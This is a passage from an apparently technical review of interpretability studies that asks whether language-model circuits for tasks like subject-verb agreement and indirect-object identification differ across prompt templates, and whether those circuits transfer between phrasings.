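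A simplified version of Wu and colleagues' counterexample shows how EAP-IG can rank edges in the wrong order. Over three steps, the activation on one edge moves by 1, 3 and 1, with gradients of 1, 0 and 1. Its effect on the metric is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, which is also its CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the total movement of 5 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets about 3.3, because it gives too much weight to the steps in which the activation moved least. The activation on a second edge moves by 1 in every step with a gradient of 1, so its effect is 3 and both methods give it 3. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first edge above the second, although patching the second would change the metric more.

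Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP never makes this mistake when the contributions of different edges are purely additive. In a real network, contributions also interact, so they tested whether CEAP helps in practice. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a larger dataset, kept the templates separate, and compared the four circuits that each method found. They did this for all three tasks in GPT-2 small, the larger GPT-2 XL, and two models from Pythia, a family of open research models. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more. CEAP's main benefit is therefore that its circuits are more stable, since they were not consistently more faithful.

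That benefit matters for premise 1 because a researcher comparing two circuits can't tell estimation error from a template effect. Error is an even bigger concern when each circuit comes from a single prompt, because averaging over prompts can't cancel it out.

### One circuit for every prompt

In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from the various templates for each of three tasks (agreement, IOI and greater-than) and used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each prompt. They did this in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Because no circuit mixes templates, differences between templates can't be averaged away.

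They compared the results in two ways. First, they ranked all the model's edges by the size of their scores on each prompt and used UMAP, which plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions, to place prompts with similar rankings near one another. Second, they calculated the Jaccard index for each of the nearly half a million pairs of circuits.

For agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fall into two groups. Circuits overlap substantially within each group but share almost no edges between groups. The map shows the same split, with one cluster in a corner and the remaining prompts elsewhere. According to Wu and colleagues, the plots for the other tasks and for Pythia-160M also show different circuits for different templates.

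The agreement result is strong evidence that phrasing can change the circuit. The overlap within each group gives a baseline that is missing when only two circuits are compared. If estimation error had caused the differences between groups, it should have reduced the overlap within each group too.

But the fifteen agreement frames, each with a singular and a plural version, make thirty templates that form only two groups. Judging by overlap alone, a researcher who had found circuits on one template from each group would have a reasonable starting point for all thirty. This is far from a separate circuit for every phrasing, and a small number of circuits might cover most phrasings of a task.

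The position of the deciding noun might explain the split. In six of the fifteen frames, including "The [noun]" and "The [nouns] said the [noun]", the deciding noun is the last word of the prompt. In the other nine it comes earlier, so attention has to carry its grammatical number to the last word. The search looks for edges that respond when the deciding noun changes, so it should find edges into and out of the relevant attention heads mainly for those nine frames. If noun position explains the split, a researcher could tell which circuit a new template will use by reading it, and premise 1 would be much less of an obstacle to prediction.

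The comparisons also depend on circuit size. Small circuits can miss edges that two templates share, while very large ones overlap by chance. Wu and colleagues chose a single size for each model and task, large enough to bring mean unfaithfulness over the 1,000 prompts below 0.2. For IOI in GPT-2 small, unfaithfulness was still above 0.2 when they stopped at 6,000 edges, nearly a fifth of the model's edges. Because these circuits are so large and still miss the threshold, differences between them are weaker evidence about how the model handles each template.

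A few outlier prompts may have kept the mean unfaithfulness high, because the rule for choosing the circuit size averages the scores of individual prompts instead of using the pooled score that Wu and colleagues recommend. In a set of a thousand prompts, one with an unfaithfulness of 80 would add 0.08 to the mean, which is two fifths of the maximum the rule allows.

The three tasks also differ in how much they vary the phrasing. The IOI prompts come from fourteen templates: seven wordings, each with the names in either order. For greater-than, Wu and colleagues list only one sentence frame, "The [noun] lasted from the year 13xy to the year 13", so any differences between the circuits for that task must come from the noun or the numbers. Such differences would suggest that a circuit may change even when the wording stays fixed, but they aren't evidence about rephrasing.

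### Circuits traced from a single run

CEAP and EAP-IG both need a corrupted prompt, and their estimates could be wrong in different ways on different templates. Such errors would produce clusters even if the model used the same circuit throughout, so evidence from a method that works differently is useful. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis et al., 2026) introduces one called ACC++, which traces a circuit from a single run of the model on a single prompt, with no corrupted prompt and no patching.

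ACC++ works backwards from the answer:

1. It starts with the components that directly affect the logit of the correct answer.
2. For each attention head among them, it identifies the earlier token that the head draws on and lists the signals that might direct it there. A signal is one earlier component's output along one particular direction. The possible directions come from a singular value decomposition of the head's weights, a standard way of breaking a matrix into simple parts. Each part pairs a direction at the token doing the looking with a direction at the token it looks at.
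3. It estimates how much each signal contributes to the head's attention to that token, then removes signals in order of importance until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit.
4. It repeats the process for the attention heads that sent those signals, and continues back towards the input.

As an invented example, suppose a head puts 0.7 of its attention on "Mary" and the threshold is 0.3. If removing one signal lowers the attention to 0.45 and removing another lowers it to 0.25, the head gets two incoming edges. A head's attention over all tokens adds up to 1, so weakening a signal at one token shifts attention to the others, and ACC++ takes this into account.

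Franco and colleagues applied ACC++ to GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B on 3,000 IOI prompts. The prompts used fifteen wordings, each with 100 prompts that put the correct name first and 100 that put it second. The researchers then clustered the circuits by repeatedly merging the most similar groups.

They traced circuits only for prompts that the model answered correctly. This probably matters little for GPT-2 small, which gets nearly all IOI prompts right. But in general it leaves out the cases where someone would most want to intervene, and a model may well use different circuits when it answers incorrectly.

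In GPT-2 small, the circuits split into two clear families according to the order of the names, while wording mattered much less. Franco and colleagues trace the difference to how the model identifies the correct name. When the correct name comes second, several heads mark it as the second item of a pair, but when it comes first, the model relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

This may explain why paraphrasing had so little effect in GPT-2 small in the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, where IOI circuits reached an index of 0.89. If their paraphrases kept the names in the same order, or kept the same mix of orders, the results of Franco and colleagues suggest that the average circuit would stay much the same. The two studies would then agree, because the paraphrases would have changed a feature of the prompt that GPT-2 small's circuits hardly depend on.

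Franco and colleagues also suggest that prompt families help explain the instability that Méloux and colleagues found under resampling. A random sample from a dataset with equal numbers of both name orders will usually contain somewhat more of one, which shifts the average scores and can add borderline edges to the circuit or remove them. But this can't be the whole explanation. All of Méloux and colleagues' agreement prompts have the form "The [noun]", so there were no templates to mix, and the circuits for the two Llama models still averaged only 0.66 and 0.69 under resampling.

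Pythia-160M behaved quite differently from GPT-2 small, despite their similar size and design. Its circuits clustered by wording, with little sign of a split by name order. For example, it used different circuits for prompts that describe the two people working at a place and prompts that describe them commuting to it. So a list of the rewordings that change the circuit in one model may not apply to another, and a researcher would have to repeat the work for each model she wants to steer.

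The sharpness of the clusters also depends on how circuits are compared. Franco and colleagues compared them as sets of components, as sets of edges, and as sets of edges labelled with the direction that each signal uses. The labelled edges gave sharp clusters, and the other two gave weaker ones. Two prompts may use the same edge between two heads but send information along different directions, and comparing edges without labels misses that difference.

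This matters because most interventions act on whole edges or heads. Ablating a head removes everything it sends, in every direction, so a difference that shows up only between directions might not affect the result. It would affect an intervention that targets a single direction. For interventions on whole edges or heads, the split by name order in GPT-2 small is therefore weaker evidence for premise 1 than the near-total lack of shared edges that Wu and colleagues found for agreement.

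The circuits of Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models, were the hardest to sort into groups. They tended to separate by name order, but without a clear boundary, and several clusters mixed prompts with different name orders and wordings. Circuits for prompts from the same template differed from each other, on average, nearly as much as circuits for prompts from the whole dataset. Franco and colleagues infer that the model is sensitive to finer details of the prompt than either factor captures. If so, steering is harder than premise 1 implies, because even a circuit found on the right template might not work for another prompt from that template.

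It is unclear whether this becomes more common as models grow. Méloux and colleagues also found less stable circuits in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, but these models differ in much besides size, and every model in the three studies has fewer than three billion parameters. The prompts are short fragments with a few slots to fill, and one word or a small set of words counts as correct. Actual users rephrasing freely would change several features at once, including some that these templates vary little, such as the length of the prompt and what comes before the question.

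## Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Circuits found on two templates can have different edges even though the model uses the same mechanism on both, meaning the same computation from prompt to answer. If edges a and b carry the same information and either one is enough for the right answer, a search that removes edges one at a time will drop whichever it tests first, because removing it changes nothing, and then have to keep the other. Testing the edges in a different order can therefore produce a different circuit for the same mechanism. So circuits that differ between templates support premise 1 only if the mechanism differs too.

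### One mechanism behind many circuits

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this objection by varying how common the words in the prompt are, which shouldn't change the mechanism. In its copying task, each prompt lists five random words, a sixth word, ten more, and then the first five again, and the model has to continue with the sixth. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training text, matched the bands for word length, and added a fifth condition that draws on all four. In each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they ran three searches per condition on freshly drawn words, which gave 75 circuits.

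Their search method, ACDC, works much like the search in the example above. It corrupts one edge at a time and drops it if the output changes by less than a set amount.

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for different bands had a mean Jaccard index of 0.366, only slightly lower than the 0.385 for circuits from separate searches on the same band. This gap was statistically reliable in all five models but never exceeded 0.032, so specialisation by band explains at most a small part of the difference between circuits.

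The researchers then ran each circuit on the other bands' prompts, with every edge outside the circuit corrupted. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits copied the right word on 88% of prompts from their own band and 86% from the others. Keeping only the edges found in at least three of the five conditions barely reduced accuracy in the four larger models.

Circuits transferred better from rarer words to common ones than the reverse. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words scored 92% on common words, while circuits for common words scored 72% on rarer ones. This is probably because the circuits for rarer words are somewhat larger and contain most of the edges in the circuits for common words. In a smaller replication on the agreement task, transfer between bands was again high, but the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger in that replication.

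One of the main results is harder to interpret. The paper reports adding each band's own edges to the edges that all five conditions share. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 0.76 on that band and by 0.73 on the others, which suggests that the added edges are not specific to that band. But in every model the gain equals the entire accuracy gap between the shared edges and a complete circuit, even though the paper reports elsewhere that edges found for only one band contribute almost nothing. The test probably added all of a circuit's remaining edges, including many that also appear in other bands' circuits and so should help on those bands anyway.

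In a further test that doesn't depend on circuits, the researchers took the residual stream at the last token of one prompt and inserted it into another. In the four larger models, the output matched the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same band changed this by at most 0.4 percentage points. However, they report results from the layer where the swap worked best, which was usually late in the network. In Pythia-410M it was layer 23 of 24, where the answer may already have been computed. Two mechanisms that compute the answer differently could therefore both pass this test.

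The best reason to trust the overall finding is a control experiment with two mechanisms known to differ. The researchers trained small transformers on prompts whose first token determines which of two rules applies: copy from the prompt, or answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, ablating attention heads impaired only the copying, and ablating MLPs impaired only the memorised answers. Repeated searches on one rule gave circuits with an index of 0.79. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21, compared with 0.14 expected from their size alone, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests that found no difference between word bands can therefore detect a real difference.

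The agreement circuits that Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2 small look more like this control than like the copying task, because their two groups share almost no edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also varied the words but not the phrasing. Its closest test of a new template removes the ten words in the middle of the copying prompt. In Pythia-160M, the circuit for the short prompts scored 83% on those and 80% on the long ones, although the short-prompt and long-prompt circuits had an index of only 0.54. This is encouraging, but removing filler changes the prompt much less than moving the deciding noun does.

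Within each model, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found almost no correlation between how much two circuits overlap and how well they transfer. In the control, however, very low overlap went with failed transfer. These results bear on Wu and colleagues' suggestion that similar circuits across templates should give researchers more confidence in an intervention. An overlap index near zero may be a useful warning, but an index of 0.4 or 0.5 is of little use unless the researcher knows what repeated searches on one template would give.

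### Heads, edges and S2 hacking

Whether two circuits look alike depends on how finely researchers compare them. An edge-level test leaves only the circuit's own edges uncorrupted, while a source-level test leaves every outgoing edge of the circuit's components uncorrupted. If a head has 200 outgoing edges and the circuit contains three of them, the edge-level test leaves those three uncorrupted and the source-level test leaves all 200.

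In Pythia-1.4B, the edges shared by all five conditions gave about 12% accuracy in an edge-level test but about 97% in a source-level test. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, most earlier studies evaluated whole components, which can make an incomplete circuit look faithful and hide differences in how components are connected.

Comparing circuits by head rather than by edge is sometimes right for interventions on whole heads, since these may have similar effects on two templates whose circuits use different edges from the same heads.

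The IOI study by Nainani and colleagues is an earlier example of circuits that share heads but differ in edges. The original circuit has 110 edges. The circuits for prompts that mention Mary two and three times use the same heads but have 120 and 130 edges. The ten edges added for each extra mention carry information about the repeated "Mary" to the heads that detect repeated names. The search somewhat favoured this result because it started from the original circuit and restored missing paths. But Nainani and colleagues also measured the effect of every head in the model and found no important new ones.

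The added edges make the circuit worse at the task. On prompts that mention Mary twice, they cut the right name's lead over the wrong one from 2.72 to 1.62, below the full model's 2.12. Nainani and colleagues call the original circuit's artificial advantage S2 hacking, after their label for the second mention of John, the subject. For example, one head that suppresses repeated names attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit, so the circuit almost always avoids the wrong name.

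This exposes a weakness in the transfer tests on the copying task, which count a circuit as transferring if it gives the right answer. By that standard, the original IOI circuit transfers almost perfectly to the altered prompts, even though the full model is handling a conflict that doesn't arise in the circuit. A transfer test should compare the circuit's output with the full model's, and count the circuit as failing if it outperforms the model.

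The two studies otherwise agree that the circuits share a common core and have extra edges that vary with the prompt. They also suggest that "one mechanism" can be too simple a description. In the IOI prompts with two mentions of Mary, GPT-2 small does better when Mary comes first, and Nainani and colleagues trace this to an early attention head that attends mainly to whichever name appears first. Name order also separates the two families of circuits that Franco and colleagues later found in GPT-2 small.

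### When another prompt gives a better circuit

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single prompt. When they ran EAP-IG on one IOI prompt, it failed to find a small faithful circuit, but circuits it found on other prompts did reproduce GPT-2 small's answer to the original. If each prompt had its own circuit and EAP-IG found it reliably, the circuit found on the original prompt should have done best.

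Wu and Barez blame the edge scores. Gradients are noisy, so an edge that carries irrelevant information can still score highly on one prompt. EAP-IG also scores each edge separately, although edges work in combination. The scores only roughly separate important edges from trivial ones, so small errors determine which borderline edges are included in the circuit. Running the search on another prompt changes those errors and sometimes produces a combination that works.

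They turned this into a method that takes up to nine paraphrases of each prompt, finds a circuit on each version, tests all the circuits on the original prompt and keeps the best. They tried it with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU dataset. Circuits of 5,000 edges, 1.3% of the model, averaged about 0.6 on a faithfulness score that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises overshooting as much as falling short. EAP-IG run on the question alone needed about 200,000 edges, more than half the model, to reach that score.

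Picking the best of ten circuits will give a better result than taking the first, even if the circuits differ only by chance, so the comparison needs controls. Wu and Barez ran two on astronomy questions. In the first, the best of ten random circuits scored near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges, so lucky edge choices alone don't explain the improvement. In the second, they added random noise to the original question's edge scores and kept the best of the resulting circuits. This also produced small, faithful circuits, though paraphrases still worked better.

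The noise control matters more for premise 1. It used no paraphrases, so the model's computation stayed the same, but slightly different scores still produced circuits of very different quality. Some of the variation between circuits found on single prompts must therefore come from the search method.

But noise doesn't explain everything. Averaging edge scores over a question and its paraphrases should cancel much of the noise, yet it worked no better than using the original question alone. Wu and Barez suggest that averaging may lower the scores of edges that matter only for the original wording, which would mean that the wording does change which edges matter.

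The evidence on wording comes from the exam questions, which the language model GPT-4o reworded without changing the answer options. The IOI "paraphrases" were other prompts from the same dataset. For one IOI prompt, Wu and Barez compared seven circuits of 500 edges: one averaged over 1,000 prompts, one found on the prompt itself and five found on other prompts. All seven shared 66 edges, whereas seven random selections of that size would almost never share one. Another 23 edges appeared in every circuit except the one found on the prompt itself. The most likely explanation is that the circuits have a common core and any single search finds only part of it.

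### One circuit that combines several mechanisms

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and take one faithful circuit for one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately mixed two unrelated tasks in one dataset and searched for a single circuit. One task was addition. The other, entity binding, gives the model a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and asks what a given box contains. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, with circuits that contain 5% of its edges:

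| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two circuits are useless on each other's task, so the model evidently solves the two tasks in different ways. Yet the mixed circuit is at least as faithful to each task as the circuit specialised for that task, because the search combined the two mechanisms in one circuit. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appear in both specialised circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The faithfulness score did not reveal that the circuit contained two mechanisms.

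The same thing could happen with a mixture of agreement frames. Doubling the output of the whole circuit would then affect different parts on different templates, and not necessarily equally.

Rai and colleagues also tested whether variants of one task share a mechanism. They built 32 variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and identified a circuit for each variant separately. They counted a circuit as transferring if it was about as faithful on another variant as that variant's own circuit. Of 136 pairs across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither.

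Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Some variants also make the task harder instead of just rewording it, for instance by adding a third person to an IOI prompt. For IOI alone, 3 of 21 pairs transferred both ways, 14 one way and 4 neither way. Every pair transferred both ways in a sequence-copying task similar to the one in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, so that study may have reached its conclusion partly because copying is unusually uniform.

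Some one-way results may also come from noise in the circuit search. Rai and colleagues resampled the test prompts to decide whether a shortfall was large enough to count, but this doesn't measure how much the circuit would change if they searched again on the same variant. The largest failures are too big for this noise to matter much. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

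Edge overlap was again a poor predictor of whether a circuit would work on another circuit's prompts. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer.

### Redundancy and compression

Wu and colleagues go beyond the evidence when they conclude from template-dependent circuits that models hold redundant algorithms for the same task and therefore compress what they have learned poorly.

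"Redundant" could mean that the model has spare routes to the same answer on the same prompt, as with backup heads. Different circuits for different templates are not evidence of this kind of redundancy. If one set of edges works only on template A and another only on template B, the model needs both sets to handle both templates. "Redundant" could also mean that one algorithm would have been enough for both templates. That is plausible for the agreement task, where a single rule gives the answer on every frame, but a rule that is simple for people to state may not be simple for a transformer to carry out when the noun that determines the answer can be anywhere in the prompt.

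Edge overlap is also a poor measure of compression. In the Pythia models, the share of a circuit's edges that appear in all five conditions falls from 74% in the smallest model to 27% in the largest. The largest model's circuits still transfer well between word bands, even though it compresses the copying task worst by this measure. Overlap probably falls because a bigger network has more equivalent routes that the search can find.

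The IOI circuits suggest that the model compresses the task fairly well. The circuits for one, two and three mentions of Mary have 110, 120 and 130 edges. Each contains the one before, so 130 edges cover all three cases, whereas separate circuits would need 360. Even in the agreement result, the best evidence for separate algorithms, the thirty templates fall into only two groups. To show that a model compresses a task poorly, researchers would need to find a smaller network that handles the same templates equally well with one shared circuit.

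### What an intervention depends on

A few observations could help to separate one mechanism with varied edges from several mechanisms:

| Test | One mechanism, varied edges | Several mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the search on one template | Circuits differ about as much as they do between templates | Circuits are much more alike than they are between templates |
| Run template A's circuit on template B, and the reverse | Output matches the full model's in both directions | Output falls short, or overshoots, in at least one |
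| Insert mid-network activations from A into B | Output follows the inserted prompt's answer | Output does not follow it |
| Delete A's circuit while the model runs on B | The behaviour disappears | Some or all of it survives |

None of these tests is conclusive alone. Two mechanisms that share many edges can pass the first, and a larger circuit may pass the second in one direction because it contains the smaller one. The third needs activations from before the model has computed its answer, as well as matching positions in the two templates, and such positions may not exist. In the fourth, backup heads can preserve the behaviour even if there is only one main mechanism.

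Whether an intervention works across templates depends less on whether they share a mechanism than on whether they use the same components. A model might apply one rule on templates A and B but use different heads for each. A researcher could fairly call that one mechanism, but ablating template A's heads would do nothing on template B. Conversely, two different mechanisms might both end in the same head, and changing that head would affect both templates.

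*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives three possible reasons for finding several circuits: the search is unstable, several small sets of edges can each reproduce the behaviour, or the model itself has several independent routes. The researchers find direct support for the first two and leave the third unresolved. The third would be the main problem for steering, because deleting one route would leave the others working. If the search is merely unstable, a researcher can repeat it and target the edges that recur.

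A better search can also improve the intervention. Wu and Barez took 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small strongly favours "he" or "she" and compared the most and least faithful of ten circuits for each. They looked for gender-related features in each circuit using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break activations into features people can label. Setting those features to zero reduced the bias by 0.81 logits with the most faithful circuits and 0.23 with the least faithful. Measured in probability, the bias fell by only 0.06, from 0.54, even with the most faithful circuits. An intervention that fails may therefore have targeted the wrong edges from the start, so failure on a new template is evidence for premise 1 only if the same intervention works well on the original template.

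The most direct test of the premise would be to delete a circuit and measure the model's accuracy on a template that wasn't used to find it. On the copying task, deleting a circuit left accuracy at no more than 0.44%, but the test prompts came from the same word band that the search had used. Most of these transfer tests instead ran the circuit by itself on new prompts, which can't show whether the full model depends on the circuit for those prompts.

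## Two tests of carrying a circuit from one phrasing to another

Two experiments applied an agreement circuit found on one kind of sentence to another kind, and their results appear to disagree. Wu and colleagues report that a circuit found on one prompt drove GPT-2 small towards the wrong verb on a second prompt. Yao and colleagues found a circuit in Pythia-1B using sentences that contain a prepositional phrase. By changing the circuit's activations, they could flip the verb in nearly every other kind of sentence they tried.

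### One pair of prompts in GPT-2 small

Wu and colleagues use prompts 93 and 858 from their 1,000 agreement prompts. Prompt 93 is "The senators like to watch television shows and", and its corrupted version begins "The senator likes". Prompt 858 is "The teachers the parent", and its corrupted version is "The teachers the parents". Prompt 858 is hard to read because it stops inside a relative clause without "that". A full sentence could be "The teachers the parent likes are on holiday". The next verb should be singular to agree with "parent".

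They searched for a circuit on each prompt separately, with a target of 826 edges. Pruning left 712 edges for prompt 93 and 754 for prompt 858. The two circuits have a Jaccard index of 0.126, so they share 164 edges, less than a quarter of either circuit. Random selections of the same sizes from GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges would share about 17 edges (712 × 754 / 32,491), for an index of 0.011. The overlap is small but about ten times what chance would give.

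Wu and colleagues then ran both circuits on both prompts, holding every edge outside the circuit at its corrupted value. The score is the probability of verbs that fit the clean prompt minus the probability of verbs that fit the corrupted one:

| | Prompt 93 | Prompt 858 |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.353 | 0.120 |
| Circuit found on the same prompt | 0.336 | 0.072 |
| Circuit found on the other prompt | 0.257 | −0.224 |

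They interpret the −0.224 as a reversal, meaning that the circuit from prompt 93 pushes the output on prompt 858 in the opposite direction to the one intended, rather than just recovering less of the intended effect. This is their only example of a reversal.

### The missing corrupted score

Their reading wrongly compares −0.224 with 0.120, the full model's score on the clean prompt. In a faithfulness test, as Hanna and colleagues explain, the score starts at the corrupted prompt's value and the circuit's edges move it from there. That value is normally negative because the corrupted prompt calls for the opposite verb form. If the starting point were 0.120, even prompt 858's own circuit, which scores 0.072, would count as pushing the score the wrong way.

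Wu and colleagues don't report the corrupted score for prompt 858. The table below shows how the meaning of −0.224 changes with different values for it:

| Corrupted score (hypothetical) | Movement due to prompt 93's circuit | Faithfulness of prompt 93's circuit | Faithfulness of prompt 858's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | +0.18 | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| −0.224 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 |
| −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.56 | 0.78 |
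| 0 | −0.22 | −1.87 | 0.60 |

Only the last two rows describe a push in the wrong direction. In the first row, the circuit from prompt 93 reproduces a third of the model's behaviour, in the right direction. The last column gives an indirect test. If prompt 858's own circuit has a faithfulness above 0.86, the other circuit didn't push the wrong way. When Wu and colleagues compared circuits across all 1,000 prompts, they chose a size that brought mean unfaithfulness below 0.2, which is too close to this threshold to show which side of it a single prompt falls on. GPT-2 small is public, so anyone could get the missing number by running it once on "The teachers the parents".

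Prompt 93's circuit may do very little on prompt 858. The clean and corrupted versions of prompt 858 are identical up to the last word. Attention heads can't draw on later tokens, so the model's activations on "The teachers the" are the same in both runs and differ only at "parent". In prompt 93, the versions differ at "senators" and "like", and attention has to carry that difference to "and". A circuit made largely of edges that carry grammatical number from earlier words would carry the same plural from "teachers" in both versions of prompt 858. The score would then stay near its corrupted value, which would be a failure to transfer but not a reversal.

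Transfer in the other direction worked much better, which Wu and colleagues don't discuss. The circuit from prompt 858 scored 0.257 on prompt 93. If the corrupted score there is zero or lower, the circuit's faithfulness is at least 0.73, even though the circuit shares fewer than a quarter of its edges with prompt 93's own circuit. This may be because these circuits don't tie edges to particular words. An edge might matter on prompt 858 because a head reads the last word's own number, while on prompt 93 the same edge could carry the number of "senators". When Rai and colleagues compared variants of a task, the most common result was also transfer in only one direction.

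It is also unclear whether the score of −0.224 favours singular or plural verbs. Wu and colleagues describe the test as moving the output from a corrupted prompt that calls for a singular verb towards a clean one that calls for a plural. This fits prompt 93, but in prompt 858 as printed, the clean prompt calls for a singular verb and the corrupted one for a plural. The printed version is probably right, because it matches one of their listed frames and because the plural "teachers" would explain why the full model favours a singular verb so weakly. If so, the negative score means that the model ended up favouring plural verbs, whereas Wu and colleagues say that it favoured singular ones.

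Calling the first circuit one that encourages plural verbs is misleading, because during the test its edges carry whatever values the current prompt produces. If a circuit found on a plural prompt worked on a singular prompt at all, it would pass on the singular subject's number just as well.

Even with the corrupted score, this result would cover only one of the 999,000 ways to carry a circuit from one prompt to another in a set of a thousand, and Wu and colleagues don't say why they chose this pair. They also report only one circuit size. Elsewhere they argue that a single prompt's score is weak evidence of whether a circuit computes what the model computes, since two quite different functions can agree at one point and differ everywhere else. To reduce this noise, they recommend taking the worst unfaithfulness at a given circuit size or any larger one. They didn't do this for prompts 93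 and 858, so the result might look different with slightly larger circuits.

The experiment suggests that a circuit from one frame can fail to reproduce the model's behaviour on another. It is weak evidence for a reversal, and it doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the circuit while the rest of the model ran normally.

### Eighteen neurons and one head in Pythia-1B

Yao and colleagues did make that kind of change. They searched for their circuit on 400 pairs of sentences such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". The result has three parts:

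- Ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns and stay near zero for singular nouns and for other words.
- One attention head, labelled L13 H7, carries the subject's number to the last word.
- Eight neurons at the last word raise or lower the probability of particular verb forms. Five of them work against the correct verb, and ablating those five increases the model's preference for it by about a quarter.

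The circuit contains about one in 6,000 of the MLP neurons in the layers and positions that Yao and colleagues considered, but it has nearly the same effect as all of those neurons and the head combined. When they replaced the activations of the neurons left out of the circuit with values from random sentences, the preference for the correct verb hardly changed, whether the random sentence had a singular or a plural subject.

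They then measured necessity and sufficiency on four sets of sentences that they hadn't used in the search. One set comes from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The gap in the table is their log-ratio metric, which is negative when the wrong verb is more probable. Most of the gaps after ablation and swapping can be calculated from the other columns.

| Sentences | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency | Normal gap | Gap after ablation | Gap after swap |
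|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase (original) | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% | 3.5 | 0.8 | −2.3 |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% | 4.5 | 0.6 | −3.5 |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% | 4.3 | 1.0 | −2.6 |
| Simple | The guard | 67% | 78% | 6.5 | 2.1 | −3.6 |
| WikiText | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% | 4.3 | 1.2 | −2.3 |

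Swapping in activations from the opposite-number sentence reverses the average preference in every set. Ablation reduces the preference in every set but never removes it. On simple sentences, a gap of 2.1 remains, so the right verb is still about eight times as probable as the wrong one. This circuit therefore gives good control over which verb form the model prefers, but ablating it is a poor way to stop the model from making verbs agree.

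The circuit also works with new vocabulary. Sufficiency was 82% with 13 new subject nouns and 85% with 36 new pairs of verb forms.

The WikiText result is a limited test of new phrasing, because nearly all of the 80 examples have a noun followed by a prepositional phrase, like the sentences used in the search. The examples do vary a lot in length and vocabulary, from "The family of four" to "The number of pilots licensed by the CAA to fly powered aircraft in 2005".

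In all five sets, the subject is the second word and the first noun. Yao and colleagues didn't test a frame like prompt 858, where another noun comes before the one that decides the verb, or one like prompt 93, where the subject already has one verb and "and" calls for another. Their success therefore came on frames other than the two that Wu and colleagues compared.

### Where the circuit transfers less well

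For most of these results, Yao and colleagues took the new activations from a version of the same sentence with the opposite grammatical number. In practice, a user who could supply that version would have little need to intervene, so the researchers also tried activations from randomly chosen sentences of another type, with a subject of the opposite number.

Activations from a different sentence type often worked just as well. On sentences with a prepositional phrase, activations from other such sentences gave a sufficiency of 84%, while activations from sentences with subject relative clauses gave 97% and those with object relative clauses gave 95%. On simple sentences, activations from the three longer types gave between 85% and 93%.

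Activations from simple sentences were much less effective when swapped into the longer sentence types. Sufficiency was 59% on sentences with a prepositional phrase, 58% on subject relative clauses and 53% on object relative clauses. At a sufficiency of about 50%, the two verb forms become equally probable, so these swaps barely change which one the model prefers.

Yao and colleagues don't explain this failure, but the position of the subject probably matters. In "The guard", the subject is also the last word, so the model doesn't need attention to carry the subject's number from an earlier word. The head may therefore produce a weaker number signal, which has less effect when the experimenter inserts it into a longer sentence. The same difference in position may explain the two groups of agreement circuits in GPT-2 small. If so, both studies are evidence that transfer is harder between prompts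 that end with the subject and prompts where the subject comes earlier.

A second failure came from adding one word. Yao and colleagues made six small changes to the sentences with a prepositional phrase and swapped activations between singular and plural versions:

| Change | Example | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | The guard near the doctors | 83% |
| Adjective on the subject | The tall guard near the doctors | 83% |
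| Adjective on the other noun | The guard near the tall doctors | 86% |
| Opening word or phrase | Apparently, the guard near the doctors | 81% |
| Opening phrase of place | At the office, the guard near the doctors | 85% |
| Longer distractor | The guard near the respected senior doctors | 88% |
| Adverb before the verb | The guard near the doctors often | 42% |

With the adverb, the swap reduced the gap from 3.70 to 0.56, whereas a complete change of answer would have taken it to −3.87. The swap's effect was therefore weakened, and the model still ranked the original verb form higher.

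Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight neurons at the last word may work only when that word ends a noun phrase. This probably isn't the full explanation. On the original sentences, swapping the attention head alone gives a sufficiency of 68%, because every later component can respond to its changed output. If the head carried number to "often" just as strongly, other neurons should have been able to use it there, and the result should have been closer to 68% than to 42%. Some of the number information probably reaches the adverb by another route. Swapping only the head on the adverb sentences would be a simple check.

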